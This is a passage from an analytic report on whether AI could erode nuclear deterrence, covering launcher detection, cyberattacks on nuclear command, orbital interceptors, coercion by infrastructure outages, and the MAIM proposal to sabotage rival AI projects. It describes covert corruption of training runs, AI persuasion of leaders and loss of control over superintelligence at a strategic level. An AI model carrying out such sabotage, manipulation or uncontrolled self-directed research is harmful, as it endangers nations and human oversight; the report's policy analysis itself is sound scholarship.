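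False alarms are another difficulty. Fetter and Sankaran note that a program that misidentified other vehicles as launchers only 0.01 per cent of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, because there are so many other vehicles. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program that did well under perfect conditions but fell to 25 per cent accuracy when the sensor's viewing angle changed, while still reporting 90 per cent success. Image recognition has improved since 2021, but nobody can train a program on a disguise that the defender has not yet revealed.

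None of this guarantees that the launchers would survive. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could persistently track China's DF-31 launchers, but thought the size of the American arsenal still put them at risk.

An attacker might be unable to shoot down the few missiles its first strike missed. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) concludes that Russia and China could easily field highly effective countermeasures against interceptors in orbit.

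### Deception and the limits of computing

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist gives a more general reason to doubt that AI will make nuclear forces visible. He argues that more data cannot be relied on to lift the fog of war. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) explains the two parts of his argument.

One problem is that the data may be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or the enemy has planted a falsehood. To decide which reports to discount, an analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, and any data that might support the theory could be false too. A defender can use AI to make this problem worse. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine deepfakes, fake signals and tricks played on radar.

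The other part comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Many arrangements of the enemy's forces may fit the same sensor readings. If each of 100 suspicious vehicles could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Extra readings rule some of them out, but they also add to the work of finding an arrangement that fits all the readings, and in the worst case that work grows faster than anyone can add computers.

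Lin notes that the worst case may seldom arise on real battlefields, and that a nearly optimal answer often takes far less computing than an optimal one. Complexity theory alone therefore gives a state little assurance. Still, a nearly optimal answer that overlooked one launcher in fifty would be useless for a splendid first strike, though excellent for most other military purposes. Deception looks like the stronger half of Geist's case, because the defender's AI can improve too, and a defender whose AI lags behind can still use nets and decoys.

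### Disabling the command system

If the attacker cannot find the weapons, it could try to block the orders to launch them. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in American NC3. That is fewer than Cortino and Murphy count, but still a great many to disable at once. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that some American, Russian and Chinese command bunkers lie at least 700 metres down in solid rock, where they would survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. The communications links use different frequencies and software, and some may use no digital technology. Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the weapons are not on a network, so an intruder cannot hack them directly.

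These protections guard against different attacks. Seven hundred metres of rock will stop a bomb, but malware could still reach the computers and cables that connect the bunker to the forces. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. He thinks such operations might at least delay a response while the attacker hunts for submarines and launchers.

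The protection that comes from old equipment is also shrinking. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that the United States is replacing analogue parts of its system with digital ones, which are faster but bring new vulnerabilities. Defenders will have AI too, and *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is already bringing it into NC3 cybersecurity. It is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and much depends on how good it already is at breaking into networks.

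### Retaliation after command is lost

Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, a practice that appears to continue. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens this "letter of last resort", which may contain an order to retaliate. The instructions are secret, and the navy destroys the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so an attacker cannot assume that the submarine will not fire.

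The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for a similar purpose. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership was gone. In most of the accounts Horowitz draws on, people still had a role. After detecting a nuclear attack, the system would contact the General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Horowitz adds that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Its present condition is also uncertain. Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, but outsiders cannot verify this.

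Both safeguards are designed for use after a nuclear attack, but a disabling attack may involve no explosions. If London's transmitters stopped working, a submarine commander would have to work out whether Britain had been destroyed or had only lost its radios. Perimeter, as Horowitz describes it, would do nothing until it detected a nuclear attack. These safeguards should therefore help to deter an adversary that plans to follow a blackout with a nuclear strike, but they offer less protection against one that disables the command system and then dictates terms. A state could build new automatic systems that respond to lost contact alone, but these would be more likely to launch by mistake.

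### Why the attacker cannot rehearse

Militaries usually test a weapon to find out whether it works, but an attacker cannot safely test a disabling attack on a rival's live nuclear command network. Even a brief shutdown of part of the network could look like the start of a first strike and provoke the launch that the attacker wants to prevent. It would also show the defender which weakness to repair. Keeping the attack ready is risky too, because it probably requires continuous access, which the defender may discover.

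The attacker therefore has to practise on a copy. Winter-Levy points out that a virtual or physical model of the target can only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of it, and states guard these networks closely. The model would also have to be up to date on the day of the attack and predict what people do, such as which backup a duty officer tries when a screen goes blank.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding the 1 per cent threshold is. Suppose the attacker starts with no idea how often its attack would fail, and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* successful rehearsals in a row, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt fails at

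1 / (*n* + 2)

Bringing this below the threshold of 10/1,010 takes 100 flawless rehearsals of the whole attack. On the real target the attacker has had none.

An AI could easily run a million simulations of the attack, but the results are reliable only if the simulated copy matches the original. Let *m* be the chance that the copy leaves out something that would let retaliation through, such as a backup radio the attacker doesn't know about. The chance of retaliation is then at least *m*, so if *m* is above the threshold, the attack is not worthwhile even if none of the simulations shows retaliation.

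The defender is in a much better position than the attacker. Lin notes that the defender knows its own systems, so it can simulate attacks on them and test countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are.

A tested weapon can fail in conditions it was not tested for, as the American Patriot missile defense system did in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris confused the Patriot. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the system needed eleven software modifications before it could function against these missiles. An attacker that fails to disable a rival's nuclear command is unlikely to have time to make even one such modification before the rival retaliates.

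For these reasons, Lalwani doubts that a president would act on an AI's assurance that it was 100 per cent certain it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy adds that leaders have a clear idea of what nuclear war would be like but a much vaguer idea of what losing a race for AGI would mean.

The difficulty of testing cyber weapons is less likely to prevent a first strike in a crisis, when a government that fears being struck first will accept a higher chance of retaliation. Fetter and Sankaran similarly think that cyber weapons are unlikely to add much to the temptation to launch a preventive nuclear strike, because they are so hard to test. But they think a state that had already decided to attack might use unproven ones to improve its chances. A government that trusts its simulations too much might also attack when it shouldn't.

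The case depends mainly on how far AI could reduce *m*. A system that had spent months analyzing a rival's manuals, messages and network traffic might give an attacker a better understanding of the target than any earlier intelligence service could. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could leave the defender vulnerable until it adapts, though they expect armies and bureaucracies to change much more slowly than the technology.

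### Does superiority bring obedience?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that the power to disarm a rival would give a state control over it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders held back because they thought the public would not tolerate such a strike, and because they wanted neither another war nor the role of aggressor. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blocking the land routes to West Berlin in 1948, and the United States responded with an airlift.

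This precedent is weaker than it looks. The early American stockpile was small, bombers had to deliver it, and the Soviet army could have advanced into western Europe in response. The United States therefore never had the option of disarming its rival quickly and safely, which a successful disabling attack would offer. Restraint was not inevitable either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. President Truman did not do this, but one president's decisions over four years are weak evidence of what another leader would do.

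Winter-Levy uses North Korea as an example of a weak state that can resist far stronger ones. The American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have had little success in coercing it on matters it cares about. Nuclear weapons are only part of the reason. North Korea resisted American pressure for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, helped by its artillery within range of Seoul and its ties to China. It also has far less digital infrastructure to lose than a rich country does, as do the Taliban, whom Winter-Levy cites as another opponent that outlasted American technology. These cases may therefore understate how much pressure an AI could put on a state that depends on computers.

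The larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't address attacks that leave nuclear forces alone. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for the power to subdue a rival without touching its deterrent, and one of their examples is an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Every submarine could survive such an attack, but the threatened state might not be able to credibly threaten to use them.

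Goldstein and Salib think nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are high enough. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Ukraine's fate was not worth a nuclear exchange to the United States. A controlling side could exploit this by cutting power to one region for a week and offering to restore it in return for a trade concession. Nuclear retaliation would be suicidal, since the controlling side would still have its own nuclear weapons.

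Winter-Levy answers that states have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents through sanctions, information operations and cyber operations. Those tools were much weaker than the ones considered here, but the record does suggest a limit to what non-nuclear coercion can achieve. A national blackout lasting months would threaten a state's survival, which would make its nuclear threat easier to believe. Neither side could be sure at what point between a week-long regional blackout and a months-long national one the threat would become credible.

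## The case that retaliation could be lost

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes nearly the opposite view to Winter-Levy and Lalwani. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he writes that superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. In his account, billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage weapons on land, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

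Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of how much a technological lead is worth. With equipment 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, the American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough.

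The comparison works better for conventional armies than for nuclear ones. A coalition that destroyed a hundred tanks for each one it lost had plainly won, but a nuclear attacker can sink nine of ten submarines and still lose its cities to the tenth. In the same war, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. A lead of months could matter only for things a country can do in months, which probably means hacking rather than building fleets of satellites.

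*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a narrower case that doesn't require superintelligence. It argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that AI could lower the cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expresses more doubt about a sudden strike and argues that nuclear weapons mostly give a state time, which is useful only if the state has its own AI industry.

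These writers describe three ways retaliation could be lost. The controlling side could delay it until its own missiles land, build sensors and interceptors in huge numbers, or coerce its rival without touching the nuclear weapons.

### Delaying retaliation until the missiles land

An attacker has to close every channel and keep it closed to silence a nuclear command system for good, but only has to slow the system down if the attacker's missiles are already in flight. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* applies this to "launch on warning", the practice of firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. The steps from the first sensor reading to the missiles clearing their silos happen in sequence, so a delay in any of them delays the launch.

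Even without AI, leaders might have too little time to retaliate. Submarines near the coast could fire missiles on low, flat trajectories that reach inland targets in about ten minutes, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and respond. Jamming and false readings would slow them further. Killing the leaders might delay a response by another ten minutes while authority passed to someone else, but it would also remove the people who could surrender.

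A cyberattack may add little against silos, which fast missiles already threaten, but it could add more against forces that survive the first ten minutes. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and many of their submarines in port, so an attacker knows where to find them. The attacker would still have to deal with the few submarines at sea. The American navy sends its submarines launch orders by very-low-frequency radio from land stations, which an attacker could bomb, and from relay aircraft, which stopped flying around the clock in 1991. The aircraft transmit with about a ninth of the power of the land stations, so an attacker could jam them more easily.

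*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that command systems have too many backups for an attacker to silence them permanently. But it argues that a few minutes or hours of confusion would let the attacker hunt the surviving forces one after another instead of having to hit them all at once.

Secrecy may be harder to achieve than delay. Pimpale discusses a plan, published by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in 2006, that called for 2,890 American warheads against Russia. The navy would have had to increase the number of submarines at sea by bringing some home late, and the air force would have had to ready its bombers unnoticed. If Russia had spotted the preparations, it could have sent its launchers into the forest and its submarines out of port, and the plan would have lost most of its targets. An attacker would also rely on malware it had never tested on the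 live network.

### The failure at F.E. Warren

One fault can cut off many weapons at once. On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles for nearly 45 minutes. Five launch control centres take turns querying the missiles over a shared channel. According to the Pentagon's account in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), one centre had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot, and officials saw no sign of malice. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the resulting jam to 50 people speaking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

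According to Air Force documents reviewed by VICE News in *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, the underlying cause was a circuit card, installed by a maintenance worker about ten hours earlier, that had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch. Crews had lost the ability to monitor a whole squadron in a similar way twice in 1998.

The fault affected a ninth of America's 450 land-based missiles. Warren had 150 of them, as the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser* (2010) reported, though Cronk mistakenly attributed all 450 to the base. The base's other two squadrons stayed fully operational.

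The Air Force said it never lost the ability to launch. Bruce Blair, a nuclear security researcher and former Minuteman launch officer, disagreed in a 2017 article that Gulf News reprinted as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*. He wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles if the president had ordered it. Both statements may be true, because the Air Force was counting on an airborne control centre to take over from the crews on the ground. That backup would help in a surprise attack only if the aircraft were ready in time.

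President Obama ordered a wider review. Blair, citing officials involved, wrote that it found internet connections at the silos that hackers could have used to shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the review, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The review remains classified, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

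The accident undermines the assumption that weapons in separate silos fail independently. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider could cause the same fault in all nine squadrons at a chosen time, and it did not affect submarines or bombers.

### Cheap sensors and interceptors

Pimpale's main argument concerns the "cost-exchange ratio", which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a country can add a missile for $1 million and its rival must spend $10 million to stop it, the country adding missiles has the advantage. Pimpale imagines that AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side, lacking good AI, still pays $1 million for a missile. The advantage then passes to the side with the interceptors.

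Pimpale expects AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. This forecast may be too cautious about software. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is harder to say how much advances in software would lower the price of a rocket.

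Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total, so total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks some of this is possible because the price of components includes a lot of hidden design and testing work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

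The boldest estimate is for a fleet of 100,000 interceptors in orbit, each weighing about a tonne, which would hit missiles as they climbed. Pimpale puts the price at about $20 billion. The total depends heavily on two guesses, as a comparison with existing prices shows:

| | Pimpale's assumption | Existing prices |
|---|---|---|
| Launch cost per kilogram | $100 | About $1,600 |
| Launching the fleet | $10 billion | $160 billion |
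| Cost of each interceptor | $100,000 | $0.88–1.47 million |
| Building the fleet | $10 billion | $88–147 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | About $250–310 billion |

The existing interceptor price is an inflation-adjusted 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for orbiting interceptors. Even the higher total is less than half of annual US defence spending.

The interceptors' orbits are a bigger obstacle than their price. Interceptors circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are too far from a given launch to help. Pimpale estimates that a defender needs 10,000 in orbit for each missile fired from one place in quick succession, so the whole fleet could stop a salvo of ten. At $200,000 per interceptor in orbit, each further missile would require another $2 billion of interceptors, so on Pimpale's own figures the cost-exchange ratio still strongly favours the side firing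 the missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* raises the same objection and estimates that stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would require more than 1,600 interceptors, with many times more for a missile that climbs faster.

A Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles, so even one missed submarine could overwhelm the fleet in orbit. Pimpale would add ground-based interceptors, of which the United States now has 44, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Pimpale thinks their price could fall from $70 million to about $3 million, and that an improved system could probably handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. To be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 320 warheads at the present hit rate, the attacker would need 13 interceptors for each warhead, or 4,160 in total. At the lower price, these would cost about $12.5 billion, excluding silos. This calculation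 assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the other 12 aimed at the same warhead.

Pimpale proposes finding submarines with a combination of methods. Radar satellites might detect the faint wake of a moving submarine, and satellites with lasers might detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a search would take thousands of drones, which is more feasible if each drone is cheap. The attacker can also wait for a cloudless day. But neither kind of satellite can detect submarines under sea ice, and Pimpale concedes that no single method would be decisive.

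The strongest point in Pimpale's favour is that imperfect measures can reinforce each other. An attacker needs 99.9 per cent reliability against each of ten submarines, and could reach it with three measures that each work nine times in ten: finding and sinking the boat, blocking its orders until the war is over, and shooting down everything it fires. All three would fail against a given boat only one time in a thousand. The calculation again requires the failures to be independent. They might not be, since a submarine that escapes detection will also fire its missiles from an unexpected place, which could make them harder to shoot down.

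*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that missile defences probably could not work alone but might intercept the missiles left after a first strike. The defences would take years to build, and a rival could respond with weapons that bypass them, such as nuclear torpedoes aimed at coastal cities or bombs smuggled in beforehand.

### Destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal

If these measures worked only in part, an attack might destroy 90 per cent of a rival's warheads. Strategists disagree about whether that would achieve anything. Talmadge (2019) distinguishes damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a country would suffer in an all-out nuclear war, from deterrence, which aims to stop the other side from attacking.

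Glaser and Fetter (2016) argue that the United States should give up damage limitation against China. They think China can defeat the effort with countermeasures, that success would add nothing to deterrence, and that trying would make nuclear escalation more likely in a crisis. Green and Long (2017) reply that damage limitation is far more feasible in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter allow, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy.

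The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Glaser explains in a policy brief that during the Cold War, American officials took damage limitation to mean denying the Soviet Union an "assured destruction" capability. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defined assured destruction as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of a country's population and half of its industry in retaliation.

China had about 600 warheads in 2025, according to a Pentagon estimate that Pimpale cites, so destroying 90 per cent would leave 60. *American Affairs* estimated that a smaller retaliation, in which 40 warheads reached major American cities, would cause around 200,000 immediate deaths and 400,000 serious injuries in each city, or 8 million deaths and 16 million serious injuries in all. That is more than ten times as many people as died in the American Civil War, but only a little over 2 per cent of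 Americans, so by McNamara's standard the first strike would have succeeded.

In the model, destroying only part of a rival's arsenal may be worthwhile for a government that fears being struck first. Disarming the rival is worth 10 to the controlling side, and full retaliation is a loss of 1,000. Suppose that destroying 90 per cent of the arsenal cuts the loss to 100, but that the remaining weapons are certain to arrive. Attacking then brings a net loss of 90, so a government would do better to attack only if it sees more than a 9 per cent chance of being struck first. If the surviving warheads could still do half the original harm, because they would hit the largest cities, that threshold would rise to 49 per cent.

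Destroying most of an arsenal would therefore make little difference in calm times but might matter a great deal in a crisis. This supports Glaser and Fetter's worry about escalation, even if Green and Long are right that the capability is feasible.

Leaders might accept more risk than the model recommends. Blair and Yali's *Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* (2006) criticised Lieber and Press for holding that the remaining risk of severe retaliation would not by itself stop American leaders from "rolling the dice". The Pentagon denied pursuing a first-strike strategy and pointed to its reductions in nuclear forces.

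Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might cut deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint in the 1940s partly to the public's horror at a first strike, and a less deadly attack would weaken that restraint.

### Coercion that leaves nuclear weapons alone

The adversary may be able to coerce the state without disarming it. Nuclear threats are hard to believe over small stakes, so the adversary could use short outages of power, bank payments and mobile networks to extract one concession at a time, expecting that no leader will start a nuclear war over a blackout.

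*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls this approach "salami-slicing", because the controlling side takes its rival's power a little at a time. In the essay's example, the United States wants China to accept Taiwan's independence. It builds up overwhelming conventional forces while its propaganda persuades the Chinese elite that a war would end in an embarrassing defeat. Automated attacks on a rival's industry and research, each deniable, could widen the gap.

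The model shows why salami-slicing might work. The threatened state would rather fight and lose 600 than concede 800 at once. But if the controlling side splits the 800 into 16 demands of 50, the state compares losing 50 with losing 600 in a war each time, and giving in looks better. Its earlier losses don't affect the comparison, because neither choice recovers them. A government that foresees the whole series should resist early, because it is choosing between losing 600 and losing 800. Salami-slicing therefore works best on a government that believes each demand will be the last.

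The controlling side takes a risk with every demand. A leader may put up with a great deal and then react violently to a minor demand because of domestic politics, fear for the regime or personal honour. If each of the 16 demands carries a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war is about 28 per cent. To keep the total below the 1 per cent threshold, each demand could carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,600. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that states might see the risk of nuclear war as worth accepting to protect their sovereignty, and a long run of demands could convince them that their sovereignty was at stake.

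An AI might reduce this risk by predicting how leaders would react, or by manipulating them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that AI persuasion will work very well on an unaided person but much less well on a leader whose own trusted AI can check the arguments. Partly for this reason, it argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent. It argues that Russia is more vulnerable because it has almost no capacity to compete in AI, and that smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable still.

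It predicts that Russia's economy will slowly decline and its political system will then collapse, as the Soviet Union's did. But the Soviet collapse had many causes, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons. America's present economic lead has given it little control over what Russia does. The argument holds only if that lead grows so large that Russia collapses, which is possible but hard to predict from one precedent.

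### Windows of vulnerability

A threatened state may be able to counter any of these methods if it has enough time. A window of vulnerability opens when an attacker's new capability starts working and closes when the defender's countermeasures do. Suppose the capability takes *a* years to build, the defender notices it after *n* years, and the defender then needs *d* years to respond. The window lasts

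*n* + *d* − *a* years

and never opens if that number is zero or less.

Pimpale expects that even with very advanced AI, new surveillance satellites would take at least a year or two and new submarines five to seven years. If the defender noticed the satellite programme on its first day and needed new submarines to counter it, the window of vulnerability would last three to six years. If the defender noticed only once the satellites were working, it would last five to seven years.

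Real programmes have been slower. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late this century. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who are affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, add that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They write that defence planning relies on the timing of both weapons building and scientific progress, and they expect AI to put the two out of step. They would prepare a wide variety of new ways to retaliate, because it may be impossible to repair the old ones quickly enough, but they admit that this could set off a destabilising arms race.

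Many countermeasures take much less time than building a submarine. A navy can change its patrol routes, and an army can put out decoys or lay spare cables. How long a window of vulnerability lasts therefore depends heavily on whether simple measures like these can counter the new capability.

American tracking of Soviet submarines shows how long the contest between hiding and finding can continue. In the 1980s longer-range missiles let the submarines stay in defended waters near home, so they no longer had to pass the American underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the Pacific Fleet, who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Fetter and Sankaran do not accept so strong a claim. If the United States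 did have that ability, it did not attack before losing it. By 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find even China's relatively noisy submarines in a crisis.

The defender's chance of noticing depends on what the attacker is improving. Better software for analysing old sonar recordings leaves nothing for a rival's satellites to photograph, so *n* may be large. A new network of sensors or 100,000 interceptors in orbit would be hard to miss, and the Soviet Union responded to American work on missile defence by greatly expanding its stockpile of warheads. An attacker might try to hide new sensors inside a civilian system, and Pimpale suggests that the United States could secretly adapt Starlink communications satellites to pick up radar echoes from submarine wakes.

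Secrecy also has drawbacks for the attacker. A hidden capability can't frighten a rival into making concessions, but revealing it gives the rival a reason to start on countermeasures. Secrecy can also alarm the rival, because a state that knows it could miss such an advance may assume that one has already happened. Pimpale expects states that merely believe their deterrents are weakening to expand their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target the rival's AI industry, even before the new sensors and interceptors are complete.

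## The case for acting before control is complete

A state that may lose its power to retaliate has a reason to act while it still can. It might do best to attack the adversary's AI while engineers are still building it. The best-known version of this argument is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that if any state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

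### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on disabling a dangerous project before it succeeds. They call this pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In this report's terms, it is usually preventive, because the rival's AI may be years from harming anyone.

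The possible actions escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and then to missile strikes on the buildings. In covert sabotage, a hacker or an insider might corrupt a training run so that months of computing produce a poor model and the engineers blame a bug. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds the assassination of leading researchers and, as the most extreme step, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks the harsher steps are much less likely.

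Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM partly as a description of incentives that already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little justification to spy on a rival's laboratories, and that preparing attacks on a rival's technology is already part of a cyber command's job. The targets are also vulnerable. Large data centres give off too much heat to be hidden easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The commitment problem gives rivals a strong motive to act. Even the winner's allies might want to stop a project whose makers could lose control of it.

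Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Governments do not currently treat training a model as an attack, which supports the RAND view. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this but expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes.

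Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. China must expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (Delaney gives this a 70 per cent chance). It must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that MAIM's success and a disastrous escalation both depend on the first two conditions and differ only in whether the United States backs down.

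Rehman and his co-authors doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that halts its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project is wrecked. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 and a failed one wastes 10. The state then does better to continue than to stop unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 100/110, or about 91 per cent. If the saboteur also punished the state with a further loss of 90, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent, but the saboteur would run a greater risk of war.

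Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter a state. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn that it was hostile. But a state might protect its data centres because it fears sabotage, and its rivals could mistake that fear for aggression.

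### Knowing when to act

A state planning sabotage needs to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Rehman compares this problem with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion, yet some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A new AI system gives off no comparable physical evidence, and even its makers may take time to recognise what they have built.

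AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that the things outsiders can count most easily, such as chips and data centres, are poor guides to AI progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than competing American models, partly because of better algorithms. An observer could also overestimate progress. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it. Since each side knows that the other could make such a mistake, each has a further reason to attack first.

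Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of real bids and 10 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so only about 32 per cent of the flagged projects would be real bids. That is far below the 75 per cent confidence required for a military strike in the earlier model.

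Covert sabotage needs much less certainty. Suppose it works half the time, and the threatened state loses 10 by attempting it, 600 if it starts a war, and 800 if the adversary's bid for dominance succeeds. With a 5 per cent chance of war, the expected loss from sabotage is 40, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the bid is real exceeds 10 per cent. The alarm would therefore justify sabotage, even though about two-thirds of the operations would hit harmless projects. If the chance of war were 25 per cent, the state would need to be 40 per cent sure, and the alarm would no longer be enough.

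Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and regular talks to improve visibility. They also expect the decisive stage of AI research to take months or years, which would give rivals time to react. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but until inspections exist, a policy of sabotage makes each mistake more dangerous.

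Critics also say MAIM has no clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that deterrence requires a clearly communicated line and a credible response to anyone who crosses it, and finds that MAIM does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy. Delaney thinks this is too fuzzy, because a state could expand its computing capacity and training runs gradually without giving rivals an obvious moment to intervene.

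Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. In both cases the victim would see the blackout or the aircraft, but outsiders might see nothing if a laboratory handed its research over to AI one task at a time.

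### Reaching the target and surviving the response

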